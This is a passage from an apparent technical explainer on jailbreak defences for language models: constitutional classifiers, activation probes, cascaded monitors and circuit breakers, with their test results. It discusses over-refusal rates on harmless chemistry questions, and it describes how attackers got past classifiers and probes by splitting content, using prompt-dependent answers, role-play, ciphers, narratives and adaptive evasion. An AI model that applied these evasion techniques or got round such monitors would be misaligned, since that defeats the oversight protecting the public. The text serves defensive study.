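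Sharma and colleagues tested this version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts rather than with human attackers. The prompts combined known techniques, including some that were not in the classifiers' training data. The researchers report that the classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of disguising a request got answers to all ten test questions.

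The researchers had already removed prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, so the 86% is not a typical success rate for jailbreaks. The 4.4% was measured on fixed prompts, so it doesn't account for human attackers who try something else when a classifier blocks them.

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Most people never ask about chemistry, but the effect on those who do was larger. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% on the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that some were due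 to limited ability in advanced chemistry.

Running the classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%, nearly all of it for processing prompts. In the sample used for the estimate, the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier had about 30 times as much text to process.

The researchers also tested the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, using written instructions and no special training. Even with 32 worked examples in its instructions, it blocked fewer jailbreaks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more than the trained classifiers. The synthetic training data therefore seems to have provided a real gain that good instructions alone did not match.

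### Two results from different systems

Two results in the paper's abstract, the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38-point rise in refusals, come from different classifiers. An intermediate version applied the improved methods to the prototype's subject matter.

| | Prototype | Improved version, same subject | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
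| Main test | Human attackers over two months | Sample of the same attackers' old prompts | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | 0.38 points more refusals |

The improved version had a lower attack success rate than the prototype on prompts that attackers had written against the prototype. Sharma and colleagues caution that this comparison may overstate the improvement, because the attackers never had a chance to look for the new version's own weaknesses.

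### The public challenge

Anyone could attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public demonstration between 3 and 10 February 2025. To pass each of the eight levels, participants had to get a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it. Sharma and colleagues focus on the 339 who passed at least one level and together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues judged a second entrant's method borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the security company that ran the challenge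 with Anthropic. The four shared $55,000.

Some of the successful approaches disguised the text so that the output classifier could not recognise it, while others used role-play or replaced incriminating words with innocent ones. Personas may therefore affect a content classifier even if its designers want it to ignore them. But Sharma and colleagues do not separate the effect of role-play from that of the other techniques, so it is unknown how much role-play contributed.

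Attackers had some advantages that they would lack in real life. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real novice would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

The published account of the challenge does not specify which version of the classifiers was tested, so the challenge's results cannot simply be added to the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds some confusion by mentioning a "bug bounty" that found one universal jailbreak. That description fits the public challenge but not the bounty programme for the prototype. The same article introduces the successor system, which classifies each answer together with its prompt.

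### Open models and OpenAI's monitor

Developers who cannot train a classifier can download one. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4, a model with 12 billion parameters, as the latest in the Llama Guard line. It accepts text and images, works best in English and runs on a single graphics processor. It labels each message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories of harm in unsafe messages. To check an answer, it also needs the user's prompt, which makes it an exchange classifier for that purpose.

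Llama Guard covers far more topics than the chemical-weapons constitution. Its 14 standard categories range from violent crime to false information about how to vote. One category covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so the default settings would not work for a medical chatbot. Developers can rewrite the categories in the instructions they give the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models, released in October 2025, that reason about a written policy before they label a text. The developer supplies the policy each time and can change a rule by editing the document, whereas changing a rule in a Constitutional Classifier would require generating new examples and training again.

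This approach is slower because the model has to work through the policy for every text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than a quick answer. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

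OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier and a slower one that OpenAI uses together on its own models. The fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the slower classifier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Checking the topic is useful against personas because a persona changes how the model speaks, not the subject it is discussing. It is less useful when the user and the model have agreed to call everything by another name.

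On a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, the July 2026 version caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful answers, and 94.8% overall. If these figures describe the same conversations and the two checks failed independently, the overall figure would have been almost 99%. The lower result suggests that some conversations get past both checks for the same reason. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so they don't show how much harmless biology the monitor blocks.

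An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was less favourable. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the flagship GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on the same test refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because the two test sets differ and SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks by the monitor. When SecureBio repeated the test on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards, the refusal rate for high-risk prompts rose to 82.9%, while the answer rate for safe ones fell to 95.3%.

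## What is gained by reading the whole exchange and the model's activations?

A classifier that reads the prompt and answer together can catch some disguised harmful exchanges in which each looks harmless alone. Reading the model's activations adds more evidence and takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. Anthropic combined the two methods in Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to its 2025 classifiers. The new system uses far less compute. It probably also resists attacks better, but attackers broke every version so rarely that the size of this improvement is uncertain.

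### Two weaknesses of separate classifiers

The output classifier in the 2025 system did not receive the prompt. In further red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the system. Some attackers spread harmful content across pieces of text that each looked innocent, so the input classifier did not flag them. Others got the model to write answers whose meaning depended on the prompt. Without the prompt, such an answer looks like harmless text about something else.

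Disguises like these make the model less capable. The researchers measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that each scattered the question and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing.

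That difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find disguises with even smaller drawbacks. Neither tested attack used answers that make sense only alongside the prompt, so the drawbacks of that kind of disguise are unknown.

### One classifier for both sides

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. While the main model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation so far. The software stores the classifier's computation on the prompt, so the classifier does not have to process the prompt again for each batch.

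Reading the whole exchange and the model's activations helps with scattered content because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer. The result tends to resemble ciphers the classifier has learned to block. It also helps with prompt-dependent answers because the classifier can see the text that gives the words their hidden meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on whole exchanges without changing it. The safeguard then needed about 50% more compute, because the Haiku classifier also had to read the answers, which a smaller model had done before.

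The researchers compared the two designs in a bounty programme. They set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

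Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half as many per attempt. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

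Few conversations relate to weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. A cascade, like OpenAI's pair of classifiers, starts with a classifier that needs little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives a simple formula for the cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write it as

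cost = C₁ + f · C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute needed to run the first and second classifiers on an exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total much.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from a newer second classifier, which alone cut computation by a factor of three.

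The first classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, so the next step was to find a much cheaper one.

A cascade also creates a new risk, because if an attacker gets a harmful exchange past the weak first classifier, it never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that even a slightly worse first stage could therefore give attackers a significant advantage.

### How the linear probe scores a token

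A linear probe can serve as the cheap first classifier. For each token t, the software joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψₜ. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Training sets both the weights W and the constant b. The score zₜ can be any number, and a standard function turns it into a probability of harm:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

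A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −3 gives 5%.

Such a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe can give one token a high score by accident, so the researchers smooth the scores. During training they average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

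z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 13. Their average is −2, which still indicates harmless text. A run of high scores would raise the average much further. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it only has to store one number.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

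Like the 2025 output classifier, the probe learns from one label per conversation but has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same friendly question about a chemistry course, and only one might become dangerous. If the two labels were equally common, an ordinary training penalty would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless in both cases.

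The researchers' solution is to weight the penalty at each token:

L = Σₜ wₜ · L_BCE(y, p̄ₜ)

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

L_BCE is the same binary cross-entropy penalty used to train the 2025 output classifier, y is the label of the whole exchange, and p̄ₜ is the probability from the smoothed score. The weights add up to 1 and are largest where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are.

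Take a harmful exchange with just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a dangerous passage that scores 2. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05 and e² is about 7.39, the weights are

- opening: 0.05 / 7.44 ≈ 0.007
- dangerous passage: 7.39 / 7.44 ≈ 0.993

Because the label is "harmful", the low score at the opening counts as a mistake, with a penalty of about 3.05, compared with only 0.13 at the dangerous passage. With equal weights, the opening would account for nearly all of the total, and training would push the probe to score ordinary openings as harmful. With the softmax weights, the opening contributes only 0.02, so the probe can keep scoring it at −3 until evidence of harm appears.

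If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, the score of 2 would be the mistake. Its penalty would be 2.13, and 99.3% of that would remain. A heavy penalty makes sense because a single high score can interrupt a user's conversation.

In the researchers' tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also worked better than the 2025 output classifier's method, which gradually shifted training towards the highest score so far.

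### What the probe notices

In the earlier 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests about biological weapons. A probe with a moving average performed about as well as a much larger separate classifier, which used 2% as much computation as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked even better but required more computation. The study did not test any of these detectors against attackers trying to evade them.

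For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. When the probe read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It beat the smaller of the two separate classifiers in the cascade and almost matched the larger one. It did worse when it read fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback because chemists and biologists will encounter this safeguard.

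The probe and the larger classifier worked better together than either did alone. They also beat a combination of the two separate classifiers, probably because the probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mix using the same exchanges they used to report the result, which could exaggerate the gain, but an equal mix did almost as well.

### The production system

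The final design combines the probe with a separate exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. To guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works like this:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model generates its answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and the separate classifier never runs.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the separate classifier scores the exchange too.
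4. The system combines the two scores, and a high enough result blocks the exchange.

The combined score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. The classifier can therefore override a false alarm from the probe, which cannot block anything without a second check.

The researchers ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a trial that recorded what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a relative compute of about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

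| System | Model guarded | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
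| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clearly large. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusal rates fell less steadily, and the production system refused more traffic than either of the two designs before it. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published for the 2025 classifiers to 0.05%. Compared with the table's rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is about 32%.

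### Is it really harder to break?

The table seems to show steady progress in robustness, but the last row depends on a single successful attack. Had the production system been as easy to break as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If successes are independent and rare, the chance of finding at most one is

e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

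Luck alone would produce a result this good about 12% of the time, or about 15% if we allow for uncertainty in the older system's rate.

The evidence that the last step, adding the probe, improved robustness is even weaker. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none nearly half the time. The probe clearly reduced the compute the system needs, but these counts can't show that it also made the system harder to break.

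The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large in favour of the exchange classifiers would occur about 4% of the time. But these calculations treat attempts as independent, and one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so they understate the uncertainty.

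The conditions changed as well. The systems guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers the earlier questions with their grading rubrics. More money and better information should help attackers, which would make the later results more impressive.

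Another change could have had the opposite effect on the figures. Attackers on the later systems no longer used up credits when they sent a prompt, so they may have sent many more prompts for each idea. This would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts even if the systems were no harder to break.

A stronger reason for caution is that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the paper. Within the programme, no single attack elicited answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. The bounty results may fairly indicate what a moderately skilled attacker can do, but they clearly underestimate what a well-equipped expert can do.

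The paper describes no comparable expert attack on the production system, so its finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours applies only to the bounty participants. Governments have tested related systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British AI testing bodies evaluated several versions of Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

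### Can attackers fool a probe?

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible if the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers, because they then have to get the model to work out a dangerous answer without producing the activations that usually accompany one.

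Attackers evade detection much more often when they know more about the detector. On an open Llama model, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that a probe caught only 65% of attempts that a search had tuned against the probe's scores. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) reports that attackers who could practise on their own copies of similar detectors evaded every existing method tested at least 79% of the time, at a 1% false positive rate. Adding a secret signal to the model's activations more than halved the evasion rate.

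Claude's users have neither its weights nor its probe, so these results do not apply directly to Claude. The results do suggest that some of the probe's strength comes from keeping it secret. The developer of an open model could not rely on that secrecy, and a user running the model could remove the probe.

Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returns strongly during answers to persona attacks but only weakly when code hides the request. A probe that keeps reading throughout the answer should therefore be more likely to catch harmful requests disguised as role-play than those hidden in code.

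### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These requests are hard to detect because an attacker's question can look much like a network defender's. Findings from this work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

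These probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's probe also reads the answer. The researchers trained them mostly on short prompts, then tested them on material unlike the training data. One test used long prompts that surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another used harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as narratives, and a grader checked that the answers to these were still harmful.

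The table shows the share of attacks that each of four detectors missed. The first three are probes, and the last is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Type of attack | Linear probe averaging all tokens | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
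| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 4 each, and the rest score −3, the average is −2.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in a very long prompt the harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones.

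The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, solves this by looking at ten tokens at a time. It calculates a weighted average within each window:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over j = t − 9 … t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. The probe has several sets of these weights, which all work the same way. The final score comes from the highest-scoring window, so the amount of harmless text around the request affects it much less.

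Using the highest score creates a different problem, because a long prompt has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. A linear probe with the moving average from the 2025 Anthropic study missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. One of Google's other designs missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe flagged 1.2% of them.

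Anthropic's production probe also uses a moving average, so it might also work less well on very long conversations. It differs from Google's probes in important ways, since it reads every layer instead of one and was trained with smoothing and a weighted penalty. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they analysed the probe, so their analysis doesn't show how well it finds a short harmful passage in a conversation many times longer.

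Training on long prompts is another solution. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The rolling-window design does nearly as well when trained only on short examples.

Every redesign worked less well against attacks spread over several turns or written as narratives than against other attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of the narratives, about five times its miss rate for short, plain requests. This is a problem for persona-agnostic safeguards because putting a request inside a story can hide it from a probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

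### How good is "comparable"?

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their best probes perform comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The performance comparison depends on how they weight each type of error. They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. With these weights, the rolling-window probe has an overall error of 2.6% and Flash has 2.0%.

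These weights are reasonable for a company whose users rarely ask about cyberattacks. But they obscure the gap on the harder tests, where the probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash. Someone mainly worried about determined attackers could reasonably prefer the more expensive classifier.

A cascade uses both detectors. Google's version allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Flash to decide. With Flash checking about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

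In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score leads only to a second check. Google's design flags the prompt without that check. This saves computation on obvious attacks too, but a harmless prompt can be flagged if the probe mistakenly gives it a high score.

### Asking the model itself

A probe reduces everything the model has computed to a number, which gives a human reviewer little information. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, reuse the same computation to get an explanation. After each response, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude names the kind of harm, states whether it refused, gives a priority for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

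On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

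Self-assessment comes after the response, so it cannot stop that response from reaching the user. It is useful for finding misuse that continues over many conversations and for showing where other classifiers need improvement. It may also be more vulnerable to personas than a separate classifier, because the model making the assessment may have spent the whole conversation in character.

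## How do circuit breakers work, and have they held up?

Circuit breakers change a model's weights so that its internal state breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content. In the original tests, they stopped most attacks and barely affected the model's general ability. In later tests, human red-teamers got harmful answers to about half of the requests they tried on one model with circuit breakers, and an automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded on every request. Newer versions refuse fewer harmless requests, but most of the evidence for them comes from tests against existing attacks.

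*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) proposed circuit breakers as an alternative to training a model against known attacks. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the model always has to compute the harmful content to write it. The method is meant to disrupt that computation, so that the request's wording matters much less.

The same should hold for personas, because a model playing a fictional chemist needs much the same chemistry knowledge as the default assistant. Unlike a linear probe, which only reads activations, a circuit breaker alters them. It also needs no separate classifier, so the protected model takes no more compute to run than the original.

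### Two sets of examples

Representation rerouting, the training method behind these circuit breakers, needs two sets of text.

The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. Zou and colleagues generated them with an uncensored language model, then removed any that closely resembled the requests they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains material that the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations and the harmless but alarming questions from XSTest.

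When a model that already refuses harmful requests, such as Llama 3, reads one, its activations may reflect the coming refusal more than the harmful content. The training could then disrupt the refusal instead. To avoid this, the researchers deleted the harmful requests from some training examples and kept only the answers. This reduced the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3 from 5.8% to 2.5%.

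For Llama 3, the retain set also included examples of refusals so that the model would keep its ability to refuse. Without these examples, the attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model became less capable in general.

### The training algorithm

Training uses two copies of the model. The original, M, stays frozen and serves as a reference. The new copy, M_cb, has adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and training changes only those. Each of the T training steps goes like this:

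1. Take a batch of harmful examples, xₛ, and a batch of examples to preserve, xᵣ.
2. Run both copies on both batches and record their activations, written rep_M and rep_cb.
3. Calculate a rerouting loss on the harmful batch and a retain loss on the other.
4. Combine the two losses and adjust the adapters to reduce the total.

The losses are

Lₛ = ReLU(cos(rep_M(xₛ), rep_cb(xₛ)))

Lᵣ = ‖rep_M(xᵣ) − rep_cb(xᵣ)‖₂

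The rerouting loss Lₛ takes the cosine similarity between the old and new activations and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is therefore zero whenever the angle between the activations is 90 degrees or more. The retain loss Lᵣ is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations, so it is zero only if they have not changed.

The total at step t is

L = cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ, where cₛ = α(1 − t/2T) and cᵣ = αt/2T

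The constant α sets the overall strength. During training, cₛ falls from α to α/2 while cᵣ rises from 0 to α/2. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting harmful content, then gradually gives more weight to preserving everything else until the two have equal weight.

The procedure takes little compute for a small model. Zou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for 150 steps in batches of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20.

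They also tried pushing harmful activations towards random directions. Some of those versions failed to train on Llama 3, and one that did train let through more attacks than the cosine version.

### An example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the loss works. Suppose the original model's activation for a piece of harmful text is (1, 0). The loss depends on where the new model's activation for the same text ends up:

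| New activation | Cosine with (1, 0) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

At (0.6, 0.8) the activation has turned part of the way, and training continues to push it. At (0, 1) it is at a right angle to the original and the penalty is zero. Turning it further does not lower the penalty, because ReLU sets negative cosines to zero.

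Now suppose that the same training step has moved the activation for a harmless text from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5). The distance is 0.5, so the retain loss is 0.5. Halfway through training with α = 10, which is the value used for Llama 3, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5. With a harmful activation at (0.6, 0.8), the total is

7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 + 1.25 = 5.75

Most of the total comes from the harmful text. At the last step, both weights are 5 and the same activations would give 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so damage to harmless text makes up almost half of the total.

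A right angle is useful because the model's later layers learned to work with activations that point in the original direction. Once the activations are at a right angle to that direction, those layers have little information they can use to produce a coherent harmful answer.

### What happens when the breaker trips

"Tripping" means that the model's activations have left their usual path, since the model contains no actual switch. The user usually sees the answer turn into nonsense. If the bakery's chatbot had a circuit breaker for its secret recipe, the ship's cook might begin in character and then produce meaningless text before mentioning the ginger.

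Circuit breakers don't always take effect at the same point. When Zou and colleagues gave a model the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations changed sharply before it wrote anything of its own. When they disguised a key word in the opening, the activations changed only after the model started writing. They report that this second pattern is common under attack, and that the model switches to nonsense before it reveals anything dangerous.

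A developer could use a probe to detect the change and show the user a clear message instead. The company Gray Swan AI made Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Cygnet's chat website similarly ends the conversation when the breaker trips.

Without such an addition, the model can keep producing nonsense after the request that caused it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked a Llama 3 model protected by representation rerouting. They reported that once the model produced gibberish, its later replies were unusable too, so they had to restart the conversation or return to an earlier point. A user who strayed near a forbidden topic by accident would have the same problem and wouldn't know why.

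### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, before and after they added circuit breakers.

| Attack | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
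| Automated prompts (AutoDAN) | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Automated prompts (TAP-T) | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Automated prompts (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised strings of text (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Answer already begun | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input numbers | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
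| Altered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The average fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3. Cygnet did better still, with an average of 0.8%.

A comparison with an older defence supports targeting harmful content instead of particular attacks. Other researchers had trained a Mistral model specifically to resist GCG. GCG succeeded slightly less often against that model than against the circuit breaker (7.8% against 11.2%), but the Mistral model's average attack success rate across all the tests was 31.7%.

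Circuit breakers also did better than probes that Zou and colleagues trained on the same data. At similar rates of false refusal, attacks in five settings succeeded 3.1% of the time against the Llama 3 circuit breaker and 9.0% of the time against a linear probe used to stop harmful answers. The attackers did not know about the probe, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the probe.

The protection still depended on the training examples. When the researchers trained separate circuit breakers on single categories of harm, each worked well within its own category. Those trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized to other harms better than those trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. A circuit breaker may therefore work whatever persona the model adopts but still miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training set.

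### Images and tools

Some models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image slightly to steer the model towards a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues tested this attack on the model LLaVA-NeXT with 133 harmful requests, each paired with an image. The attack succeeded on 91.0% of them without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. Scores on two tests of ordinary image tasks stayed about the same after circuit breakers were added. When the model was instead just instructed to avoid harm, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time.

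In another test, an agent version of Llama 3 received 100 requests to do something harmful with a tool, such as sending a fraudulent email. It complied with 58% of them without a circuit breaker and 8% with one. When software forced the model to begin its response with a call to the tool, those figures rose to 82% and 14%. The model scored slightly higher on a standard test of tool use with the circuit breaker (76.0) than without it (74.8).

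A circuit breaker can disrupt a harmful tool call while the model is still writing it. But one in seven of the forced harmful calls still went through, which would be far too many for an agent with access to a bank account.

### The cost to ordinary users

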